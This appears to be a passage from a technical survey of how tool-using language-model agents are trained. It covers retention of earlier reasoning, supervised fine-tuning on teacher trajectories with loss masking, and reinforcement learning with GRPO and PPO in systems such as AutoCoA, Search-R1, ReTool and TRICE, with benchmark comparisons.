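A coding agent may lose less because much of what it works out ends up in files, which it can read again. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, using small models trained to solve problems by writing and running Python code. In one problem, the model has to find the weight of a pizza, but its first program fails because "import" is misspelled. Its next response identifies the misspelling and cites its "previous analysis" for the answer, 9/5. The failed program also contained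 a comment with the same calculation and result, so the model would still have had the answer if the software had deleted its reasoning.

He and colleagues also compared keeping and discarding earlier reasoning on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark. Keeping it raised the score on all seven. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. Each problem was run eight times, so this is about 10 more correct attempts out of 240. On MATH500, which is easier, the relative gain was only 3.2%. The improvement on all seven benchmarks is better evidence than any single gain. The tasks were also short, with training trajectories averaging about four rounds, so there was little earlier reasoning to discard.

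Liu and colleagues found that keeping earlier reasoning raised the scores of existing Qwen3 models by about 2 to 5 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark from the previous section. The random seed alone can shift these scores by up to about 3 points, so the lower end of the range could be noise. The upper end would be substantial for such small models. Qwen3-4B scored 22.7 with its reasoning kept, so losing 3 to 5 points would lower its score by about 13% to 22%.

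OpenAI has also reported an improvement for GPT-5, a much stronger model. According to the AI news site The Decoder, which cites OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, the model's score on part of Tau-Bench rose from 73.9% to 78.2% after a switch from the Chat Completions interface to Responses, with earlier reasoning passed back. PromptHub, which makes prompt-management software, says the tasks were the retail set, in which the model helps a shop's customers. The gain of 4.3 points is far smaller than M2's 23 on Tau^2, although the benchmarks and models differ. The switch may also have changed something besides whether earlier reasoning was kept.

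### Lost information and unfamiliar input

None of these comparisons is between a model trained to work with its earlier reasoning and one trained to work without it. MiniMax removed the earlier reasoning from its model after training, and Liu and colleagues did the same with Qwen3. OpenAI's figures compare one model under two interfaces. He and colleagues trained models with and without thinking, but none of their training settings had a model think and then continue without its earlier thoughts.

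Removing the reasoning takes away the information it contained and also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. M2 was trained on examples in which reasoning came before each earlier call, but after the deletion its context contains a series of calls with no reasoning between them. It might continue that pattern and reason less, or it might handle the unfamiliar context badly.

To separate the two effects, let S(keep, discard) be the score of a model trained with its reasoning kept and then run with it discarded. The published comparisons measure S(keep, keep) − S(keep, discard), which is the sum of two differences:

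- S(keep, keep) − S(discard, discard), the advantage of retention when each model gets the kind of input it trained on
- S(discard, discard) − S(keep, discard), the penalty for an unfamiliar input

M2 was trained with its earlier reasoning kept. It scores 44.0 on BrowseComp when that reasoning is also kept at test time, and 31.4 when it is discarded. Suppose, hypothetically, that a version of M2 both trained and tested with its reasoning discarded scored 38. Losing the reasoning would then account for 6 points of the 12.6-point drop, and the unfamiliar input would account for the other 6.6. Nobody has published the score needed to calculate the actual split for any of these models.

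A model trained with its earlier reasoning discarded might do quite well, because it could learn to put important conclusions in text that isn't deleted, such as a code comment or a short note to the user. A model trained with its reasoning kept has no reason to learn this, and M2 had no chance to learn it during MiniMax's test.

The unfamiliar input may not explain much of M2's loss, however. MiniMax designed its reinforcement learning system to work with hundreds of agent frameworks, some of which shorten or rewrite the history between calls. If M2 trained on enough of these altered histories, missing reasoning would not have been entirely new to it. Liu and colleagues point out that many multi-turn training datasets omit the intermediate reasoning, so for other models, histories that retain it could be the less familiar input.

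It is unclear whether He and colleagues trained their model with earlier reasoning kept or discarded. Their formulas include earlier thoughts in the context during training, which suggests that discarding them created the mismatch between training and evaluation. But the AIME 2025 score with reasoning discarded, 25.8%, is also the main score they report for their 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, so they may have discarded earlier thoughts in their main evaluation too. If they also did so in training, keeping the reasoning improved the score even though the model had not been trained on such input, and the comparison understates the value of keeping it.

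The distinction matters most to developers deciding how to train a new model. Someone who runs M2 as it is loses the full 12.6 points on BrowseComp by discarding its reasoning, whatever the cause. If their framework cannot pass earlier reasoning back to the model, they still have to decide whether to let it think. DeepSeek advises turning thinking off in that case, but He and colleagues' results suggest leaving it on for mathematics. A version of their model trained without thinking scored 14.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 25.8% for the version that reasoned before each call but had that reasoning discarded afterward.

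## Supervised fine-tuning on example trajectories

How a model handles its earlier reasoning depends largely on the trajectories it trained on. ReAct could use handwritten examples because each prompt held six at most. Supervised fine-tuning usually takes thousands of examples, so developers generate them with other models.

### Where the examples come from

The usual method is to record a stronger model, called the teacher, solving tasks with real tools. For *VSearcher* (2026), a web-search agent, the teacher was Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking. It could make up to 30 tool calls per question, and each response had to contain thinking followed by either one call or an answer. The developers used rejection sampling, discarding every trajectory with a wrong final answer, and trained on the 1,301 that remained.

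A trajectory can reach the right answer and still be a poor example. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) reports that even strong models often repeat themselves, call undefined tools, garble the arguments or fail to retry after an error. Its developers used a set of rules to clean up the trajectories. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a filter that checks for failed tool calls, broken formats and wrong answers, then has a language model judge the overall quality. The filter left 33,000 trajectories.

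Lucky guesses are harder to catch. The Finnish film question has only two possible answers, so a teacher that skips the search and guesses will be right half the time. Suppose it searches properly in 60 of 100 attempts and gets all of those right, but guesses in the other 40. A filter that checks only the answer keeps 80 trajectories, and a quarter of them teach the student to guess. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, MiniMax guards against this in its web-research data by accepting a trajectory only if the answer rests on evidence the model retrieved.

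The choice of questions also affects what the student can learn. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed questions to require long searches. They linked Wikipedia entries into trees and blurred the facts, so that "Albert Einstein" became "a famous physicist" and 1992 became the early 1990s. They then dropped the questions that OpenAI's o3 never solved in several attempts. In a sample of 800 of the resulting trajectories, o3 made an average of 20.3 tool calls. On questions from ASearcher, an earlier dataset, it averaged 5.4 calls with a median of one, so a student trained on those trajectories would see little reasoning between calls.

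A model can also be its own teacher. *ActICL* (2026), which trains models to gather material into their context and answer from it, samples several attempts from each model before any training and keeps about 4,000 successful ones per model. Because each model then trains on its own text, it doesn't have to imitate an unfamiliar style, but it gets no examples of tasks it never solves.

### Reasoning written to fit the calls

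OpenAI does not release o3's reasoning, so the trajectories InfoAgent's developers recorded from o3 contained tool calls and results but no reasoning. The developers later had o3 write concise reasoning for the intermediate steps, then trained their model, based on Qwen3-14B, on the combined text.

Other developers replace reasoning they already have. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) uses GPT-5 to produce trajectories for questions about space and layout in images. To add variety, a second model, from the Qwen3-VL family, then rewrites the thoughts but leaves the calls, observations and answers unchanged. *FaithEyes* (2026) goes further with one part of its data, in which a model judges whether an image produced by a tool is helpful. The prompt gives the model the correct verdict and asks for a reason that fits it, without mentioning the hint.

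Reasoning of this kind explains a decision that a person or model has already made. For the film question, a model given the call a2 could easily write that a documentary is a film and so the last entry must be right, but the teacher may have chosen the call for a different reason. If the model could also see o2, it might justify the search with facts that the search had not yet found.

The student may still benefit, because it learns to predict each call from all the text before it, including the reasoning. Its own calls can therefore come to depend on the reasoning it writes, even if the teacher's calls did not depend on the reasoning shown in the training data. The strength of this dependence has to be measured, and a high score after training is not enough to establish it.

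### Which tokens count

Supervised fine-tuning lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the example text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which trains on 30,395 demonstrations, uses the standard form:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_{i ∈ A(z)} log π_θ(z_i | z_{<i}) ]

Here z is a whole trajectory written out as tokens, and z_i is the token at position i. π_θ(z_i | z_{<i}) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that token given all earlier tokens. E is the average over the training examples. A(z) is the set of positions that hold the assistant's own tokens, so the sum skips all other tokens, which is called loss masking.

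For the film question, the mask looks like this:

| Piece of the trajectory | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| Instructions, tool description and question | No |
| r1: I should look up both titles | Yes |
| a1: search for "Adam Clayton Powell", and the end-of-turn token | Yes |
| o1: list of similar titles | No |
| r2: a documentary is a film, so I need the last entry | Yes |
| a2: search for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)", and the end-of-turn token | Yes |
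| o2: description of the documentary | No |
| r3, the answer and the end-of-turn token | Yes |

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the word "film" in a2. With natural logarithms, that token adds −log 0.5 = 0.69 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 would reduce this to 0.11. The same word also appears in o1, where the model could not have predicted it. At a probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6 to the loss, but the mask removes this term.

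The model still reads o1 and learns to choose a2 based on it, but it isn't trained to write o1. Without the mask, observations could make up most of the text the model is trained to write. In the earlier example of a step with 400 tokens of reasoning, a 50-token call and an 800-token result, the result makes up 64% of the tokens. The model would spend much of its training learning to produce search results that the search engine already supplies.

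Once the observations are masked, most of the remaining tokens are reasoning. The call has to be exactly right, but it makes up only 50 of the remaining 450 tokens, or 11%. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore sets up a comparison between the usual loss and one that also masks the reasoning, leaving only the calls and the final answer. A model trained with the second loss would still have the example reasoning in its context but would not be trained to generate it.

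Developers face a similar choice about mistakes in the examples. In some *FaithEyes* trajectories, the first call is wrong and the second corrects it. A model trained on both might learn to make the mistake first, so *FaithEyes* masks the first call and trains only on the second. He et al. insert failures into trajectories so that the model learns to recover from them. The two approaches are compatible, since a failed call can stay in the model's context while the model is trained only on the recovery.

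This kind of training doesn't run any tools because the examples already contain the tool results. That reduces the resources needed, but the student always continues from the teacher's previous steps during training. If it later writes a bad query of its own, it may get a result unlike any in the examples.

### AutoCoA's three stages of imitation

In AutoCoA, Zhang and colleagues split supervised fine-tuning into three stages, and their results show roughly what each one adds. They started with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model of the same kind generated the examples from HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The larger model could search a local copy of Wikipedia for some questions and had to reason from memory for others.

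The first stage trains the model to decide when to search, using 1,500 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair begin the same way, then one searches while the other keeps reasoning without a tool. The only continuation that reaches the right answer is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In most pairs the chosen one searches, but Zhang and colleagues included some that succeed without searching, so that the model doesn't learn to search every time.

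The model's score for a continuation x is its average log-probability per token:

P(x | c) = (1/|x|) Σ_i log π_θ(x_i | c, x_{<i})

The contrastive loss compares the two scores:

L_contra = −log σ[ P(x_chosen | c) − P(x_rejected | c) ]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the chosen continuation's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

However, this loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are −1.0 for the chosen continuation and −1.2 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.60. If they drop to −3.0 and −5.0, the loss falls to 0.13, even though the typical probability of a token in the chosen continuation has fallen from about 37% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues saw both scores fall together in training and worried that the model would collapse. They added a second term, L_aux = −P(x_chosen | c), and minimised L_contra + αL_aux,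 where α is the new term's weight. In the example, L_aux rises from 1 to 3, which penalises the drop in the chosen continuation's score.

The second stage teaches the model how to search by fine-tuning it on whole trajectories, with the observations masked out of the loss. It uses 5,000 examples with searches and 1,000 without; the latter should help the model keep its ability to reason unaided. The loss as printed in the paper lacks its minus sign, so minimising it would make the examples less likely. It also divides by the length of the whole trajectory, including observations, so each token the model writes counts for less when the search results are long.

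The third stage uses the same examples but removes the mask, so the model also learns to predict the search results. It can later write a query, generate the result itself and continue. Zhang and colleagues wanted this for reinforcement learning, where thousands of real searches are slow and expensive.

When a model simulates a search engine, it can return only what is already stored in its weights or what it makes up. If the model has never learned of a film called *Adam Clayton Powell*, its simulated search won't reliably find one. The model can still practise searching and reading results, but it may also be rewarded for a made-up result that happens to lead to the right answer.

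### What each stage added

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on two sets of single-fact questions and four sets of multi-step questions. The scores below are averages over the six sets and use exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which scores several attempts at each question against one another.

| Model or training | Average exact match |
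|---|---|
| Starting model, no search | 11.8 |
| Starting model, prompted to search in the style of ReAct | 15.2 |
| When-to-search stage only | 22.7 |
| Masked trajectories only | 29.5 |
| When-to-search stage, then masked trajectories | 32.0 |
| All three stages, including observation prediction | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.7 |
| All three stages, then reinforcement learning with simulated search | 31.7 |
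| All three stages, then mostly simulated and some real search | 33.4 |
| First two stages, then reinforcement learning with real search | 33.9 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. The first two stages raise the score by 16.8 points, and reinforcement learning with real search adds only 1.9. Reinforcement learning alone reaches a score of 23.7, despite running for 50% more steps.

Teaching the model first when to search and then how to search adds 2.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra 1,500 pairs rather than the order of the stages. About one point of it comes from Bamboogle, the smallest of the six question sets.

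Simulated search may have contributed very little to the full pipeline's score of 33.4. Learning to predict observations lowered the score from 32.0 to 31.3, and 96 steps of purely simulated reinforcement learning raised it only to 31.7. Replacing the last 16 of those steps with real search raised it to 33.4, but Zhang and colleagues did not test 16 real steps without the 80 simulated ones before them. Still, the full pipeline scores only half a point below training with real search throughout, and it leads by 38.9 to 38.5 when a language model judges whether the answers match in meaning.

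The rise from 15.2 to 33.9 shows the effect of training but not of interleaving, because the prompted model also reasons between searches. Measuring the effect of interleaving would require a second model trained on the same trajectories with the reasoning between calls removed, and Zhang and colleagues tested no such variant. The prompted baseline is also weak. Qwen-7B, a base model without special training for reasoning, scored higher, at 19.6, with the same kind of prompt. Training did help with longer tasks. The prompted model succeeded mainly on questions where it made one or two searches, while the trained models kept fairly high accuracy at five.

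Imitation's share of the gain varies across benchmarks. On BrowseComp, where questions can take dozens of searches, InfoAgent's starting model scored 1.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 4.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.3%. On WebWalkerQA, another web-search test, the same model went from 22.9% to 41.5% to 52.7%, so imitation contributed more than reinforcement learning. AutoCoA's questions are more like WebWalkerQA's, and its reinforcement learning was brief, which may explain why imitation accounted for so much of its gain.

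### How DeepSeek and MiniMax start their models

DeepSeek had plenty of data on reasoning without tools and on tool use without reasoning, but needed trajectories that combined them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes using a prompt to produce these. The system prompt for the reasoning data instructs the model to think between tags before answering, and the one for the tool data describes a Python interpreter and the format for calling it. A third prompt combines the two, instructing the model to run Python repeatedly within its thinking, up to 20 times, and to start early.

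DeepSeek acknowledges that the resulting reasoning may lack robustness, but says the model occasionally produces the desired trajectories. That is enough for a cold start, a first stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. If only 5% of attempts succeed, a batch of 16 attempts at the same task has a 56% chance of including at least one success to reinforce.

DeepSeek uses supervised fine-tuning again later in its process. It first trains separate specialist models through reinforcement learning, in areas such as mathematics, coding agents and search agents. These specialists generate the training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples perform only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closes the gap.

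MiniMax puts more effort into constructing the examples. For M2, it built many interleaved trajectories covering chat, reasoning, code and office work. For the office and web-research tasks, it rotated between several strong teacher models and changed the agent software from run to run so that the student model would not depend on one arrangement of tools. When the task is to build an application, another agent launches the application and clicks through it before MiniMax accepts the trajectory.

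MiniMax also changes the prompt between recording and training. For example, its experts noticed that early models overused gradient backgrounds on websites, so they added design guidelines to the teacher's instructions. MiniMax then deletes parts of those instructions from the training examples. The student trains on well-designed sites without all the advice that produced them, and learns to design that way by default. Something similar could work for interleaving, with a teacher instructed to reason after every result and a student trained on examples that omit the instruction.

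### A recipe for a model that already reasons

A strong reasoning model may rarely call a new tool. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (May 2026), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 reasoning models access to Python and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and the 30-billion-parameter model made practically none. Their scores still fell, from 54.3 to 50.3 for the smaller model and from 66.0 to 58.0 for the larger. The models made too few calls for bad results from Python to explain the drop, so the altered prompt seems to have disturbed their reasoning.

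Cheng and colleagues compared two possible teachers for the smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with Python, but they used Python differently. GPT-OSS wrote short pieces of code, averaging 137 tokens, and reused variables from its earlier calls. M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used Python on 66.4% of problems, compared with 99.7% for GPT-OSS.

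The students differed much more. Each trained on 16,000 trajectories from its teacher. GPT-OSS's student made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote 37,200 tokens, while M2.7's student made 1.2 calls, wrote 68,300 tokens and was less accurate. Cheng and colleagues argue that a small model can write short snippets more reliably, and that frequent results give it more chances to adjust its reasoning. The comparison shows that two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students, but it can't separate the effect of snippet length from the effect of how often the teacher used Python at all.

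They then chose problems on which the teacher did substantially better with Python than without, so that the examples would show the tool being useful. They also mixed in trajectories without tools and removed any over 16,000 tokens. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's scores with Python at each step. HMMT 2025 is another mathematics competition.

| Training examples | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME |
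|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| Tool trajectories, random problems | 69.6 | 52.3 |
| Tool trajectories, problems where Python helped the teacher | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| The same, mixed with text-only trajectories | 78.3 | 53.0 |
| The same mix, no more than 16,000 tokens each | 82.5 | 53.3 |

Each choice appears to help on HMMT, but BeyondAIME scores hardly change after the first round of training. The model tries each of HMMT's 30 problems eight times, so the 5.4-point gain from choosing better problems is only 13 more correct attempts out of 240. On BeyondAIME, the best fine-tuned model with Python still scores slightly below the 54.3 that the original model gets without Python.

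The text-only examples matter more for the model's performance without Python. Training on tool trajectories alone lowered its BeyondAIME score without Python from 54.3 to 34.1, and the model hit the length limit on 44% of attempts. In one case it wrote a program, invented the output and treated that output as evidence. It did this for several rounds, then wrote nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times. AutoCoA's third stage deliberately teaches a model to invent observations, but here doing so ruined the answer. Mixing in text-only trajectories raised the score to 49.0, still below the original 54.3.

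### When to stop imitating

The amount of training also matters. Cheng and colleagues tracked the 30-billion-parameter model over repeated passes through the examples. At first it learned to call tools more often but learned little about using them well, and accuracy fell. One early version got stuck in a loop of more than 80 calls, repeatedly using the wrong name for a tool and getting the same error. Later the calls became useful and accuracy rose. After that, the model increasingly copied incidental features of the teacher's responses, such as their length.

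Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from versions of the model that had passed through the examples 1, 8 and 16 times. The 1-pass and 16-pass versions eventually collapsed, while the 8-pass version kept improving. Before reinforcement learning, the 16-pass version had been more accurate than the 8-pass version on single attempts, so choosing between them by accuracy alone would have favored the one that later collapsed. They recommend also watching response length and pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on correct solutions even if the model finds them only occasionally.

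The reinforcement learning stage used 4,325 hard problems, each with and without Python, and rewarded only correct final answers. The finished models, called TRICE, scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025 with Python. Their BeyondAIME scores help separate the effects of tools and training:

| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TRICE-4B | 58.5 | 71.3 |
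| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| TRICE-30B | 71.0 | 82.5 |

Python access lowers the smaller model's score by 4 points before training and raises it by 12.8 afterwards. For the larger model, it lowers the score by 8 points before training and raises it by 11.5 afterwards. Training improves scores by only about 4 to 5 points when the models are tested without Python, so most of the improvement comes from combining training with Python access. The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored about 53 with Python before reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitation mainly prepared it to learn from its own attempts. The four scores for each size can't isolate the effect of reasoning between calls, since no version calls Python without it.

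### When more realistic data makes a model worse

Training on multi-turn trajectories can hurt a model's performance on multi-turn tasks more than training on isolated calls does. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on about 700 single-turn examples and another on about 700 multi-turn ones. The model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL fell from 22.7 to 20.2 after single-turn training and to 15.9 after multi-turn training.

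According to the appendix, this result comes from reinforcement learning, over 20 passes through the data. The main text calls the method only "fine-tuning", so readers could mistake it for supervised fine-tuning. The result is still relevant to imitation because the training rewarded the model for producing exactly the calls in the recorded example, even if those calls were poor choices.

Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation is that errors and ambiguities build up over a multi-turn example, and a call that counts as correct in an early turn may lead to trouble later. They also point out that the training examples didn't much resemble the benchmark. On a measure of textual similarity, the multi-turn examples scored 0.063 against BFCL's multi-turn tasks, while those tasks scored 0.132 against one another. But low similarity can't explain why the multi-turn examples did far more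 damage than the single-turn examples, which had nearly the same score, 0.065.

The two sets differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues removed single-turn problems that the model already solved every time, but did not filter the multi-turn trajectories. The single-turn reward required the model to write its thinking and its call in the right tags, while the multi-turn reward checked only the call. Each result comes from a single training run. The 6.8-point drop is too large to be benchmark noise, but the number of turns may not have caused it.

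Better multi-turn data did not have the same effect. Liu and colleagues later filtered a different collection, keeping conversations of two to six turns. They dropped any that a stronger model failed in all eight attempts or that required more than one call in a single response. With an improved system prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 37.2 on the multi-turn tasks before training on this kind of data and 39.4 afterwards.

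## Reinforcement learning over whole trajectories

In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own earlier steps, including bad queries and the tools' responses to them, instead of from a teacher's steps. Training requires only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote and a score for the finished attempt, so it can be done without knowing how a search engine or interpreter works inside.

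### One training step

A training step goes as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of tasks, and the model attempts each one several times. The tools are live, so every search or program actually runs and its result enters the context.
2. A checker scores each finished rollout, for example by comparing its answer with a reference answer.
3. The software converts the scores into advantages. A positive advantage means that a rollout did better than expected, and a negative one means that it did worse.
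4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages become less likely. It skips the observations.
5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

Search-R1, by Jin and colleagues, includes a question about the city and state where the singer behind the fragrance Curious was born. The singer is Britney Spears, who was born in McComb, Mississippi. Suppose the model generates four rollouts, each earning a reward of 1 for exactly the right answer and 0 for anything else. Rollout 2 below copies the answer of a model that Jin and colleagues trained without search, and the other three are invented.

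| Rollout | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the fragrance, then for Spears's birthplace, and answers "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Assumes from memory that the singer is Beyoncé and answers "Houston" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Searches for the fragrance, finds Spears and guesses "Los Angeles, California" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Makes the same two searches as rollout 1 but answers only "McComb" | 0 | −0.58 |

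These advantages come from GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Rollout 4 therefore discourages its two sensible searches because an incomplete answer followed them, although rollout 1 encourages the same searches more strongly. Some methods avoid this problem by giving separate credit to individual steps.

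The advantages depend on how many of the four rollouts succeed:

| Successes out of four | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | None to score |

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no learning signal about the task. This happens often. A model that solves a task 95% of the time will succeed on all four rollouts in 81% of groups, and one that solves it 5% of the time will fail on all four equally often.

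Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare outcomes more weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, so the example's advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. But Lambert notes that a hard task the model solves only once may be the one it should learn most from, and that Dr. GRPO gives that success less weight.

### The masked, clipped objective

The trainer maximises an objective that combines the advantages with the model's token probabilities. Jin and colleagues write GRPO's version with the observations masked out:

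J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_{t: I(y_{i,t}) = 1} min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here y_{i,t} is token t of rollout i. The mask I(y_{i,t}) is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if it came from a tool, and n_i is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout i. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout.

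The clip limits how far a batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. Suppose the model gave the word "birthplace" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote rollout 1, and ε is 0.2. Once training raises this to 0.36, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective gives no further push upward. For a word with the same starting probability in a failed rollout, the downward push stops at 0.24. The clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, when all the ratios are 1, but it matters when the trainer makes further updates from the same batch. Search-R1 splits each batch of 512 into two halves, so the weights have already changed by the time it trains on the second half.

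The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Search-R1 sets the term's weight, β, to 0.001, and some developers set it to zero.

Dividing by n_i makes each rollout count equally, whatever its length. As a side effect, training discourages long failures less strongly, because each token in a failed rollout of 600 tokens gets half the weight it would in a failed rollout of 300. Lambert describes two alternatives, weighting every token in the batch equally and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

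The mask matters at least as much here as it does in supervised fine-tuning. Without it, a successful rollout would train the model to write the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved, and a failed one would train it not to. Jin and colleagues tested the mask on seven sets of questions. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact matches with the mask and 34.3% without it. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven sets, although they call the improvement consistent.

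### Search-R1: learning to search

Search-R1 starts with no example trajectories, so the model has to discover useful searches during training. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 500 steps, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Each rollout could take up to four actions, and each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains a model to reason and search without example trajectories, using GRPO.

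The averages below are for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Method | Searches | Reinforcement learning | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | 18.1 |
| One retrieval, then an answer | Yes | No | 30.4 |
| Prompted to alternate reasoning and retrieval (IRCoT) | Yes | No | 23.9 |
| Reasoning without search | No | Yes | 27.6 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | Yes | Yes | 43.1 |
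| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | Yes | Yes | 38.5 |

Of the two base models trained by reinforcement learning, the one with search scored 15.5 points higher. Training also helps a model use search well. Without this training, a model prompted to alternate reasoning and retrieval did worse than one that retrieved three passages and answered. The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning between searches, because every trained model that searches repeatedly also reasons between searches.

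Jin and colleagues report a 41% relative improvement over a single retrieval, but this figure compares their best result, from the base model, with an instruction-tuned model using retrieval. When both start from the instruction-tuned model, the improvement is 27%.

These results come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in a rollout, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO instead compares it with the rewards of the other rollouts in the group, which saves the memory for the second model. In Search-R1, GRPO scored about one point higher for three of the four models, but for the 7-billion-parameter base model it scored 35.0 against PPO's 43.1. GRPO learned faster, but its training eventually collapsed. Jin and colleagues evaluated collapsed runs at their last stable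 checkpoint, so the comparison partly measures how long each run stayed stable.

The number of passages returned per search during training also affected the model's average score, which was 37.5 with one passage, 43.1 with three and 40.0 with five. A single passage often does not contain the answer. Jin and colleagues suggest that with five, the irrelevant passages may teach the model to use its search results less.

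### ReTool: learning to calculate with code

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026; first released in April 2025) applied reinforcement learning to competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Unlike Search-R1, ReTool begins with supervised fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues had a model replace the hand calculations in written solutions with code and its output, then discarded examples with wrong final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remaining examples for two passes.

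Feng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning (PPO) with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. They masked the interpreter's output, both results and error messages, out of the loss.

| Model, all based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
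| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The full method reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 after 400 training steps, while the text-only version reached 40.0% after 1,080. Each AIME has 30 problems, and Feng and colleagues ran each problem 32 times, so sampling noise cannot explain the 27-point gap. The gap shows the value of having an interpreter during both training and testing. Reinforcement learning added 26.1 points beyond supervised fine-tuning on AIME 2024 and 14.8 on AIME 2025.

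Training also changed how the model solved problems. Its average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as code replaced long calculations, and its programs became almost five times as long. In one case, a program failed because it called an undefined function, and the model wrote "Oops" and then a corrected version. Feng and colleagues had included no explicit examples of such corrections. They estimated how often they occurred by looking for words like "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one. By this rough measure, corrections peaked early in training and became rarer as the code improved.

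These scores were strong in early 2025, but newer models have scored well above them. The 4-billion-parameter TRICE model from the previous section, an eighth of ReTool's size, scored 96.7% on AIME 2025 with Python, and MiniMax's M2.7 scored 94.2% on AIME 2026. M2.7 also scored 77.8% on BrowseComp, a search test much harder than the question sets in Search-R1.

### Tool-N1: matching recorded function calls

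This kind of training can be done without live tools. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, applies GRPO to recorded function calls. It splits each recorded conversation into single steps and gives the model everything before each step as context. The model writes its reasoning and one response containing its calls, and software compares those calls with the recorded ones. No tool runs, so the model never receives the results of its own calls.

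The reward is 1 if the reasoning and calls are in the right tags and the function names and arguments all match the recorded calls, and 0 otherwise. The order of the arguments doesn't matter, whereas supervised fine-tuning would penalise a correct call that listed them in a different order. The recorded data doesn't need to include any reasoning, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning's content.

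Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average on BFCL's single-turn tasks from 76.95 to 84.82. GPT-4o scored 83.97. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also compared training methods on the same 5,518 examples, for which DeepSeek-R1 had supplied reasoning:

| Training | Average on BFCL single-turn tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of calls only | 81.47 |
| Imitation of calls and reasoning | 82.71 |
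| Imitation on half the data, then reinforcement learning on the other half | 83.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on half the data | 83.01 |
| Reinforcement learning on all the data | 83.24 |

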